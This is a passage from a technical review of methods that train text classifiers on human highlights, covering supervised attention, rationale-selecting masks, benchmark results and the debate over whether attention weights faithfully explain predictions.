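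The first part learns good attention for the source tasks. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions, computes the contextual representations h. All source tasks share this encoder, but each has its own attention weights α and final layer. Training minimises the ordinary label loss, L_label, so α becomes larger on words that help to predict the beer ratings.

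The second part makes beer and hotel reviews look alike to the rest of the system. One loss, L_lm, trains the encoder to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it, which requires no labels and so can use hotel reviews too. A further layer then transforms each representation:

h′ = Wh + b

Another loss, L_wd, measures the Wasserstein distance between the transformed beer and hotel representations. This is roughly the average distance the points of one group would have to move to match the other group. Minimising it removes differences that would reveal whether a representation came from a beer or a hotel review.

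The third part predicts attention from highlights. For each word, it receives the transformed representation h′, a one or zero for whether the word is highlighted, and the frequency with which that word is highlighted across the task. It produces a list of weights α̂, and training compares this list with the attention α from the first part:

L_att = max(0, 1 − cos(α, α̂) − 0.1)

A cosine distance of up to 0.1 therefore costs nothing, and a distance of 0.42 costs 0.32. The complete objective adds the four losses:

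L = L_label + λ_att L_att + λ_lm L_lm + λ_wd L_wd

For the transfer from beer to hotels, Bao and colleagues set λ_att to 0.01, λ_lm to 0.1 and λ_wd to 0.01. For transfers between aspects of beer, they dropped the Wasserstein term, because source and target reviews come from the same collection.

The third part needs highlights for tens of thousands of beer reviews, which would be too expensive to collect from people. Bao and colleagues instead generated them with a select-then-predict model based on Tao Lei and colleagues' 2016 design, trained to make short selections. R2A therefore learns how a machine's selections correspond to attention, then applies the same correspondence to human highlights. This can work only to the extent that the two kinds of highlights are similar.

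### Transfer to a task with 200 examples

For each target task, five students highlighted 200 reviews, half positive and half negative. The trained R2A model converted their highlights into attention weights. Bao and colleagues then trained a new classifier on those 200 reviews, starting from R2A's encoder and using the weights as its attention target.

They compared it with three classifiers of the same architecture and starting point. One used no highlights, one used the raw highlights as its attention target, and one used the oracle attention. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

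| Target task | No highlights | Raw highlights | Derived attention | Oracle attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer look | 72.75 | 76.41 | 79.53 | 80.29 |
| Beer aroma | 69.92 | 76.45 | 77.94 | 78.11 |
| Beer palate | 74.66 | 73.40 | 75.24 | 75.50 |
| Hotel location | 80.42 | 82.10 | 84.52 | 85.43 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 86.95 | 87.15 | 90.66 | 92.09 |
| Hotel service | 87.37 | 86.40 | 89.93 | 92.42 |

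Raw highlights lowered accuracy on two of the six tasks, from 74.66% to 73.40% on beer palate and from 87.37% to 86.40% on hotel service. Derived attention beat raw highlights on every task, by 1.5 to 3.5 points, and came within one point of the oracle on four of the six. Since the classifiers differ only in their attention targets, these results support the argument that the form of the target matters.

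The older sentence-weighting method of Zhang and colleagues offers some further support. Its weights are estimated probabilities, so they too can express degrees of relevance. Bao and colleagues trained it on the same 200 reviews, without any beer data for the hotel tasks. It still beat raw word-level highlights on cleanliness (89.01%) and service (87.91%), but did worse on location and all three beer tasks.

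Derived attention also reduced the amount of annotation needed. Without highlights, an attention-based classifier needed about 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three hotel tasks to match the accuracy that R2A reached with 200 highlighted reviews. Highlighting roughly doubles the time an annotator spends on a review, so 200 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 400 reviews with labels alone. Removing either the language-modelling loss or the Wasserstein loss lowered accuracy on all three tasks, by about two points on location and by less than one point on the others.

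Bao and colleagues measured the average cosine distance to the oracle attention on the hotel training reviews. The distance was 0.52 for the human highlights and 0.24 for the derived attention on location, 0.59 and 0.31 on cleanliness, and 0.58 and 0.29 on service. They attribute the higher accuracy to this smaller distance, which is reasonable. But the oracle is only the attention of another network, trained on more data, and its weights also apply to contextual representations.

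They did not test faithfulness. No experiment deleted or replaced words to see whether the classifier's predictions followed its attention. The model that generated the beer highlights includes a predictor that labels reviews from selected words alone, but this predictor is used only to supply training data, and the final classifier reads the whole review.

### Results across models and tasks

Most of these experiments used one kind of network each. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared four models under similar conditions. BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT let every word attend to the whole text. Pythia and GPT-Neo are small GPT-type models, in which each word can attend only to earlier ones. All four have 110 to 160 million parameters.

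Kamp and colleagues used 14 versions of six datasets, which cover argument detection, film sentiment, hate speech, language inference and simpler questions such as whether a sentence contains a person's name. They trained every model three times on each version, with and without supervising the last layer's attention, and divided the supervised model's F1 score by the unsupervised one's. A ratio above 1 means supervision helped. They estimated an interval around each ratio. In the table, a gain is consistent if the whole interval lies above 1.

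| Model | Versions with a gain, out of 14 | Consistent gains | Ratio for arguments on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 0.97 |

Supervision helped in 27 of the 56 combinations, and consistently in ten. The intervals are rough because each combination had three runs, but the results give little reason to expect a gain from supervised attention on a new model or task.

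In the task in the last column, the model learns to recognise arguments on some topics, such as the minimum wage, and is tested on others. Such models tend to learn the vocabulary of their training topics instead of what makes a sentence an argument. Supervision raised BERT's F1 on new topics from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar ones. This gain is consistent with the highlights having steered BERT away from topic words. But the other three models got worse on the same data with the same highlights, so supervising attention doesn't produce this benefit in general. Ferreira and colleagues also found that supervised attention does not reliably help outside the training domain.

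The largest ratio in the study, 1.22, was for ModernBERT on hate speech. Its F1 was only 0.50 without supervision, and even after the gain it was below the 0.66 that BERT reached without supervision. On e-SNLI, BERT's ratio was 1.00. This is consistent with the 0.4-point gain reported by Stacey and colleagues, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.004. They had also chosen the best heads and tuned the strength of the supervision, whereas Kamp and colleagues mostly kept default settings.

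Kamp and colleagues also varied how they combined the highlights of several annotators. For hate speech, a target containing every word that any annotator had marked usually gave a higher ratio than one containing only the words that all of them had marked (1.07 versus 1.03 for Pythia). This counts somewhat against the idea that highlights include too many words to serve as targets, although neither version grades words by their importance, as Bao and colleagues recommend.

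Two of Kamp and colleagues' secondary results bear on reliance. If supervision made a model depend on the highlighted words, the sufficiency of those words should move towards zero. It did not for BERT or Pythia, the two models they checked, although the problem with testing models on fragments applies here too. They also expected supervised models from different training runs to agree more often, because they had all been trained with the same highlights. Agreement rose on ten of the 14 versions for BERT but on only eight for Pythia.

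A developer also could not use sufficiency to predict where supervision will help. Across the six datasets, the correlation between a dataset's sufficiency and the benefit for BERT was −0.49. This is the expected direction, but with six data points the correlation is far from significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed weaker correlations or none.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

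Recent work on hate speech shows that attention and accuracy are only loosely connected. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain while supervising one attention head. As they raised the weight on the attention loss from 0 to 100, the score for matching the human highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the F1 of the predicted labels barely changed. At their preferred setting, F1 was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for a published BERT model without attention supervision.

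They present this as a benefit, since the explanations improve without reducing accuracy. But it is also a reason to doubt that the labels depend heavily on where this head attends. If they did, moving nearly all of its attention to other words should have changed accuracy noticeably. The rest of the network may have adapted during training, so stable accuracy doesn't prove that the head is unimportant, but it is what one would see if the displayed weights had little to do with the prediction.

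An example from Eilertsen and colleagues also supports this. In a friendly post, the writer uses a reclaimed slur for an acquaintance. The supervised head put 99% of its attention on that word, and the model correctly labelled the post as inoffensive. A display of that head's attention would therefore show a slur as the reason for an inoffensive label. The friendly context presumably also influenced the prediction, either through the word's contextual representation or through the unsupervised heads.

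Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, applied the same method to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Their annotators highlighted the words that expressed a moral judgement, such as an accusation of betrayal, instead of the words that made a comment hateful. Supervision raised the overlap score by 0.074 and F1 by 0.008. Accuracy rose by 0.0004, which is equivalent to less than one additional correct classification on a test set of about 700 comments.

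Both groups also report comprehensiveness. Eilertsen and colleagues measured 0.417 with supervision, compared with 0.447 for the unsupervised BERT model. Vargas and colleagues found that it fell by 0.020 with supervision, which they attribute to more concise explanations. In both cases, supervised explanations matched the human highlights better, but deleting the explanations affected the prediction slightly less.

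Agreement between a model's attention and human highlights can improve even without attention supervision. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) added human rationales to the training data as extra texts and measured how much the most attended words in 2,446 clinical reports overlapped with the words annotators had highlighted. Models trained on rationales alone had the lowest overlap. In one of the two attention designs tested, adding more ordinary labelled reports raised the overlap about as much as adding the rationales did. A high agreement score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned from highlights, let alone that it depends on the highlighted words.

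### Attention steered by predicted rationales

Except for sentence weighting, the methods described so far use highlights only during training. Some newer systems combine highlights with model-generated targets. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech project, first trains attention towards human rationales, then replaces those rationales with targets from an automatic explanation method.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, go further and let predicted rationales steer the attention at test time. Their system, CHARM, detects moral themes such as care or loyalty in online posts. It builds on Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. A selector estimates for each word the probability that it belongs to a human rationale, and the system blends these estimates, rescaled as weights, with ordinary attention:

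a = (1 − α) a_base + α a_rationale

The system then uses the blended weights to add up the contextual representations. It learns the mixing weight α, a number between 0 and 1. If α were 0.8, a word with an ordinary weight of 0.10 and a rationale weight of zero would have a blended weight of 0.02.

This resembles a select-then-predict model, since a selector trained on human highlights determines which words count, but the other words can still affect the prediction in three ways. They keep some weight as long as α is below 1. They can also affect the representations of the selected words, and training on rationales cannot reduce this effect because Fu and Rizoiu freeze the language model before they train the selector. Finally, the system scores each text with a dictionary of words about cooperation and passes those scores directly to the classifier, bypassing the attention.

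Fu and Rizoiu tested the value of the rationales by retraining the system without them. With rationales, F1 was higher on seven of nine evaluations. The largest gain, 0.07, came on a set of only 132 short scenarios. F1 also depends on the cut-off above which the system assigns a label, whereas AUC doesn't. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a random example with a label above one without it. It never improved by more than 0.01, so the rationales did little to help the system tell the labels apart.

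The explanations changed much more. Their average overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.14 to 0.62, comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.25, and sufficiency improved from 0.20 to 0.02. Fu and Rizoiu conclude that the selected words causally support the predictions. The scores do show that deleting those words matters, but not that training on rationales made the classifier depend on them more, because the two versions of the system select different words. A selector without rationale training picks mostly words that people consider irrelevant, and deleting such words would have little effect on any competent classifier. Deleting the same words from both versions and comparing the results would separate the effect of a better choice of words from that of a change in the classifier.

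## Training experiments with supervised selection masks

Human highlights can train a selector as directly as they train attention weights, but the label loss is harder to use. Suppose the selector gives "dull" in "Acme made a dull film" a probability of 0.6, and the model keeps every word above 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.61 changes neither the mask nor the prediction, so the label loss gives the selector no gradient. The cross-entropy term does provide one, because it compares the probability itself with the annotator's choice before the model applies the cutoff. Developers therefore need a special method only if they want the label loss to influence the selector too.

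### Learning from random masks

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the standard select-then-predict model and trained it without human rationales. Their selector gives each word a probability, and the model draws a random mask z from these probabilities. Each mask has a cost:

cost(z) = label loss + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

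The last term favours whole phrases over scattered words. Training lowers the average cost over all possible masks. This average changes smoothly with the selector's probabilities, so it has a gradient even though a single mask does not. But a 20-word review has more than a million possible masks. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrite the gradient as an average that they can estimate from a few random draws, a method known as REINFORCE:

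gradient = average of cost(z) × ∇ ln p(z)

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the selector keeps "dull" with probability 0.5 and drops everything else. The label loss is 0.60 if the predictor receives "dull" and 0.69 if it receives only blanks, so the true derivative with respect to the probability is 0.60 − 0.69 = −0.09. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.60/0.5 = 1.20, and one that drops it gives −0.69/0.5 = −1.38. Both are more than ten times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign, so the estimate is reliable only when averaged over many draws.

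The method worked well on beer reviews. Lei and colleagues found that the share of selected words that came from sentences about the aspect being rated was 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. When they instead selected the words with the largest weights in an ordinary attention model, the shares were 81%, 88% and 65%.

### Smooth approximations of a mask

Another approach replaces the random yes-or-no draw with a number that changes smoothly with the selector's probability p. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use a common version called Gumbel-softmax. For one word, the mask entry is

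m = exp((ln p + g₁)/τ) / [exp((ln p + g₁)/τ) + exp((ln(1 − p) + g₂)/τ)]

Here g₁ and g₂ are random numbers and τ is a setting called the temperature. With p = 0.6, g₁ = 0.2 and g₂ = 0.9, the entry is 0.43 at a temperature of 1 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1. Once the model has drawn the random numbers, m is an ordinary function of p, so gradients can pass through it. A low temperature brings the entries close to zero or one, but never exactly to either.

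Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution called HardKuma that does produce exact zeros and ones. The model draws a uniform random number u and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
t = −0.1 + 1.2k
m = t, cut off at 0 and 1

The selector sets a and b for each word. If both are 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and a mask entry of exactly zero. A draw of 0.5 gives an entry of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and an entry of exactly one. At these values of a and b, about 16% of draws give zero, 21% give one and the rest fall in between. The chance of a zero has a simple formula, so the developer can train the selector to keep roughly a chosen share of the text. On the same beer task, Bastings and colleagues raised the shares of correctly selected words to 98%, 97% and 90%, again without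 human rationales in training.

At test time, the model from Bastings and colleagues gives each word a mask entry of zero, one or a fraction, depending on which of these three outcomes is most likely. The guarantee from the input mask covers only words with an entry of exactly zero, so a display has to highlight every word with a nonzero entry, however small. Bastings and colleagues count all of these words as selected.

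### How the selector and predictor lock each other in

Joint training has a second problem that better gradients do not solve. The predictor learns only from the words the selector passes on. If the selector chooses poor words at first, the predictor becomes good at using them, and better choices then raise the loss because the predictor has not learned to use those.

Yu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* with a two-sentence text in which the first sentence is the better evidence. The table gives their example losses.

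| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If the selector and predictor have both settled on sentence 2, the loss is 2. It rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so changing either one alone doesn't help, although the loss would fall to 1 if both switched.

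Small steps don't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The two predictions have average losses of 20 − 19π and 2 + 8π. Even if training always finds the better of the two, the loss climbs from 2 at π = 0 to 7.33 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1 at π = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can never curve upwards. The low points therefore tend to lie at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice.

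Soft attention has a better-shaped loss under certain assumptions, because its predictor receives both sentences and can learn from each. Yu and colleagues' method, A2R, uses this by adding a second predictor during training. The selector's output serves as attention weights for the extra predictor and as selection probabilities for the ordinary, masked predictor. The selector learns from the extra predictor's label loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. After training, the developer discards the extra predictor, so only the masked one makes predictions and the exclusion guarantee still holds.

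To test A2R, Yu and colleagues put a comma or full stop at the start of beer reviews so that the punctuation mark alone matched the label 75% of the time. The task was to predict the palate rating, which the first sentence almost never discusses. A standard jointly trained model selected the first sentence in every test review and still labelled 80.0% of the reviews correctly. A2R selected the first sentence in 22.0% of reviews and reached 82.8% accuracy, and the F1 for agreement with human highlights rose from 0.6% to 47.9%. But when the researchers first trained the predictor on opening sentences alone for 20 rounds, A2R still selected the first sentence in 97% of palate reviews.

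None of these models used highlights in training. Highlights should weaken the lock-in because they give the selector a training signal that doesn't depend on the predictor. In the two-sentence example, a highlight on sentence 1 adds −λ ln π to the loss, which becomes infinite at π = 0. But with λ = 1, the loss still has a local minimum at π = 1/8, where the selector picks the wrong sentence seven times out of eight. This minimum disappears only when λ exceeds about 5.3, so a weak rationale loss may leave a jointly trained model stuck.

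### Training the selector first

A developer who has human highlights can avoid both problems by training the selector only on those highlights and then training a separate predictor. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, using articles that averaged 4,200 words. Each question names a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome, and the model must decide whether the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not differ. Doctors answered more than 10,000 such questions and marked the supporting passages.

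Lehman and colleagues used these passages in two ways. In one, a pipeline, a first network picks out sentences that appear to contain evidence, and a second network answers the question from those sentences. In the other, a network reads the whole article, and they trained its attention on the marked passages before training it on the answers.

| Model | F1 for the answer |
|---|---|
| Pipeline trained on the doctors' passages | 0.417 |
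| Question alone, without the article | 0.472 |
| Attention over the whole article, no passages in training | 0.505 |
| Attention trained first on the doctors' passages | 0.520 |
| Network that receives the doctors' passages at test time | 0.739 |

The pipeline did worse than a network that never saw the article. The selector was probably the weak point, since a network that received the right passages scored far higher. Supervised attention scored about ten points higher than the pipeline, but it put less than 14% of its weight on the doctors' evidence. Its ability to tell evidence from other words peaked during the first stage of training and fell sharply once the researchers started training on the answers. Keeping the attention fixed during the second stage gave poor results. In a pipeline, the label loss cannot undo what the selector has learned, because the selector's training is already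 over.

### Supervised masks on the ERASER benchmark

DeYoung and colleagues tested several of these designs on all seven ERASER datasets. They trained the joint model of Lei and colleagues both with and without human rationales. They also ran Lehman and colleagues' sentence pipeline and a version called BERT-to-BERT, which uses one BERT network as the selector and another as the predictor. Both pipelines learn from human rationales.

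In the table, the first number in each cell is the label score (accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the others). The second is word F1, which measures the agreement between selected and highlighted words. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and Evidence Inference is Lehman and colleagues' medical dataset. The full-context model reads the whole text without selecting any words.

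| Dataset | Full-context model | Joint, no rationales | Joint, with rationales | Sentence pipeline | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.471 / 0.123 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.411 / 0.127 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.750 / 0.139 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
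| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.691 / 0.523 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.614 / 0.140 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | – | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | – | 0.733 / 0.701 |

Human rationales changed the joint model's selections much more than its labels. On e-SNLI, word F1 rose from 0.379 to 0.692, while the label score rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. On MultiRC, word F1 rose from zero to 0.456 and the label score rose by 0.007. But word F1 fell slightly on Movie Reviews and stayed at zero on the two datasets with the longest texts.

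Supervised attention showed the same pattern, but its predictions may never have depended much on the attention weights. A masked predictor receives different words when the mask changes, so a stable score suggests that more than one selection is enough to predict the label, or that the choice of words leaks the label. High agreement with the human highlights is also more informative with a mask, because if the selected words exactly match the highlights, the predictor has read nothing else in the masked text.

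The zeros need a different explanation. DeYoung and colleagues report that REINFORCE training broke down on MultiRC and CoS-E for the joint model without rationales. Yet the model's label scores on those datasets were close to the full-context model's. If the mask did not cover the question or the answer choices, the predictor may have relied on them. Lehman and colleagues' question-only network shows that such reliance can give a misleadingly good score.

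### Why the pipeline's scores varied so much

BERT-to-BERT did slightly better than the full-context model on FEVER (0.877 against 0.870), but much worse on Movie Reviews (0.860 against 0.970) and e-SNLI (0.733 against 0.960). These differences do not isolate the effect of a mask on performance.

On most of the datasets, BERT-to-BERT can select only whole sentences, while the joint model can select any words. DeYoung and colleagues suggest this may explain why the joint model predicts labels better. This explanation fits Movie Reviews, where annotators highlighted phrases, but not e-SNLI or CoS-E, where BERT-to-BERT also selects single words.

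A mismatch between training and testing is a more likely cause on e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues trained the pipeline's predictor on human rationales but tested it on the selector's predictions, so its training data had no selections with missing or superfluous words. The joint model's predictor learned from its own selector's choices, including the mistakes. The two models' selections matched the highlights about equally well on e-SNLI, with word F1 of 0.701 and 0.692, but the joint model's label score was 18 points higher. Leakage could add to this gap. The pipeline's predictor may have learned to infer the label from where annotators placed their highlights, which becomes unreliable when the selector makes mistakes. The joint selector, however, could have learned to signal the label through the words it selects.

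The pipeline and the full-context model also used different networks. BERT could not process the long texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ in one pass, so the full-context model used older word vectors for those datasets. The pipeline could use BERT because it handled the text in pieces, and its higher score on Evidence Inference (0.708 versus 0.429) may come mostly from the better network. Carton et al. and Chen et al. later made closer comparisons between masked and unmasked predictors.

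ERASER doesn't compare the faithfulness of supervised masks and supervised attention either, because DeYoung and colleagues assumed the masked models were faithful and scored only explanations of the full-context model. One of these explanations was the model's attention, which they do not describe as trained on human rationales. On FEVER, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for randomly chosen words. LIME, an attribution method that removes words and records how the prediction changes, scored 0.212 on the same model. Attention therefore scored low because it picked out words poorly, since removing other words had a much larger effect.

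### Attention scores as training labels for a selector

Attention can still be useful for choosing words even if it explains its own model badly. In a method called FRESH, Jain and colleagues first train a full-context BERT and score each word by its attention or by a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the word affects the output. They mark either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. These marks can serve as the mask directly or as training labels for a selector. Finally, they train a new predictor on the selected text alone.

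FRESH avoids random masks and joint training, so the selector and predictor cannot reinforce each other's poor choices. Its predictor, unlike the one in BERT-to-BERT, trains on the same kind of selections it receives at test time. The table gives label F1 for the best variant of each method. All methods used BERT-type networks and kept the same share of the text.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, differentiable mask | FRESH |
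|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference, abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH came within one point of the full-text model on Movie Reviews and MultiRC, and did better than both joint methods on every dataset except news topics. Its advantage is slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues tried four variants of FRESH and two of each joint method. FRESH was also much more stable. On the short film reviews, the REINFORCE model's F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random starting points, while FRESH's stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Both joint methods also tended to select either the entire text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to impose the length limit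 at test time.

They then added human rationales to the selector's training labels. On Evidence Inference, this improved FRESH slightly and the joint model considerably. Neither model improved on MultiRC. Human rationales apparently help a model that struggles to learn a selection, and matter less when attention or gradients already provide usable labels.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify film reviews from the selected text alone. People were right 92% of the time with continuous passages from FRESH, 99% with human rationales, and 84% with random passages of the same length. Film reviews evidently contain many passages that reveal their label, so a high score from a masked predictor does not mean that the selector found the evidence an annotator would choose.

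### Selectors built on pretrained language models

More recent work has focused on selectors built from pretrained language models such as BERT, and much of it uses human rationales only for testing. Yue and colleagues are an exception, and their comparison includes results for Paranjape and colleagues' masked model, trained either without highlights or with highlights on a quarter of the training texts. All figures are percentages.

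| Dataset | Label F1, no highlights | Label F1, 25% highlighted | Word F1, no highlights | Word F1, 25% highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 84.0 | 85.4 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| MultiRC | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 | 63.4 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.3 | 46.7 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| FEVER | 84.7 | 88.8 | 42.7 | 63.9 |

Training on a quarter of the highlights more than doubled agreement on MultiRC and raised it by 21 points on FEVER, where label F1 also rose by about four points. The effects were smaller on the other three datasets, and label F1 fell on BoolQ.

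Yue and colleagues' own method also uses highlights to find misleading words. They train a selector without highlights and look for runs of at least three words that it selects but annotators left unmarked. One such run, in a film review, is a remark about the film's lukewarm reception on review sites. One version of the method then trains the predictor to give every label the same probability when it receives only such a run. Applied to "Acme made", this would directly target the predictor's reliance on the studio name by pushing it towards 0.50 for each label. But human rationales are often incomplete, so the method may also teach the predictor to ignore valid evidence that an annotator didn't mark.

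The term "supervised rationalization" can be misleading in this work. Yue and colleagues' basic supervised model trains its selector on highlights, but its predictor reads the entire text. Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM (2026) also trains a selector on human rationales, but neither model has the exclusion guarantee.

A stronger language model does not necessarily make a better selector. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with a GRU, a much smaller network that reads text word by word. On reviews of beer aroma, the standard joint model without highlights reached a word F1 of 41.8% with a one-layer GRU and 32.0% with BERT. They attribute BERT's lower score to its last layers, where the vectors for different words become so similar that a selector has trouble telling them apart.

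Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, blame the training objective instead. Once the selector has found most of the evidence, the predictor is already confident, so finding the rest barely lowers the label loss. They therefore train the selector to maximise the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected text, on the theory that a network produces longer vectors for input it has learned to use. With BERT on beer aroma, this raised word F1 from 32.0% to 57.6% and accuracy from 84.0% to 91.0%. They did not use highlights in training either.

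Yuan and colleagues reached a word F1 of 64.0% on the same aspect, also without training on highlights. They used the first seven layers of one BERT as the selector and the rest as the predictor, and removed words in stages within the selector. They write that the predictor uses only the selected words at test time, but their formula for removing words multiplies contextual representations by the mask. If the later layers continue from those representations, this is a late mask, and the vector for "dull" could still carry information about "Acme" into the prediction.

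## Tests of what a model with supervised attention relies on

To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers have to change something in the text or inside the network and check whether the prediction changes. Several groups ran such tests on attention in 2019, using recurrent networks trained without human highlights, and disagreed about the results. Their disagreement matters for supervised attention because adding highlights changes how such a network is trained but not how information can flow through it.

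### Replacing the weights of a trained network

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that if attention weights explain predictions, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their tests used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions before the attention layer.

For the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a task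 of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, τ was only about 0.1.

When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, which suggests that much of the problem came from the encoder mixing information across words. They acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, and that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But that noise should also have weakened the match between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was closer on every dataset except one.

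For the second condition, they kept the encoder's vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, attention was highest on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They found similar replacement weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

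An example shows how a prediction can stay nearly the same after such changes. Suppose the encoder has spread the influence of "Acme" over the whole review, so that the five positions in "Acme made a dull film" have scores of −2.4, −2.1, −2.0, −2.2 and −2.3. Attention takes a weighted average of these scores, which must lie between −2.4 and −2.0, so P(negative) stays between 0.88 and 0.92 whatever the weights are.

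Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the importance of the vectors they multiply, regardless of which input words those vectors draw on. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted label changed. For 84% to 90% of the test texts, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the label in their recurrent networks with attention over sentences.

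They then removed weights one after another until the label changed. In every network with an encoder, removing weights in order of their gradients changed the label in fewer steps at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did. Labels changed after fewer removals when each vector drew only on neighbouring words, and after fewer still without any encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. So attention was a poor guide even to which vectors mattered to the label, and it was worst in the networks that mixed the most context.

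### A network trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the replacement weights separately for each text, and that no trained network had produced them. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. On the two news tasks, fixing all the attention weights at the same value lowered F1 by less than one point, so they stopped using those tasks as evidence in the dispute. On the diabetes task, the same change lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

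They then trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, its loss was

loss = TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ × KL(a₂ ‖ a₁)

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two networks' outputs, a₁ and a₂ are their attention weights, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The second network lowers its loss by matching the first network's predictions and moving its attention away from the first network's. On IMDB, it reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the first network, and its output probabilities differed by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap. This shift is large, though smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested was possible.

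Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the new weights were as good as the old ones by using each set as fixed weights in a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table gives the network's F1.

| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
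| Second network's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention evidently picked out words that help to predict the label, and on three tasks the second network's attention was much less useful. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, because human highlights would probably also work well as fixed weights, and they come from no network at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their result should worry anyone who wants attention to give the only faithful explanation.

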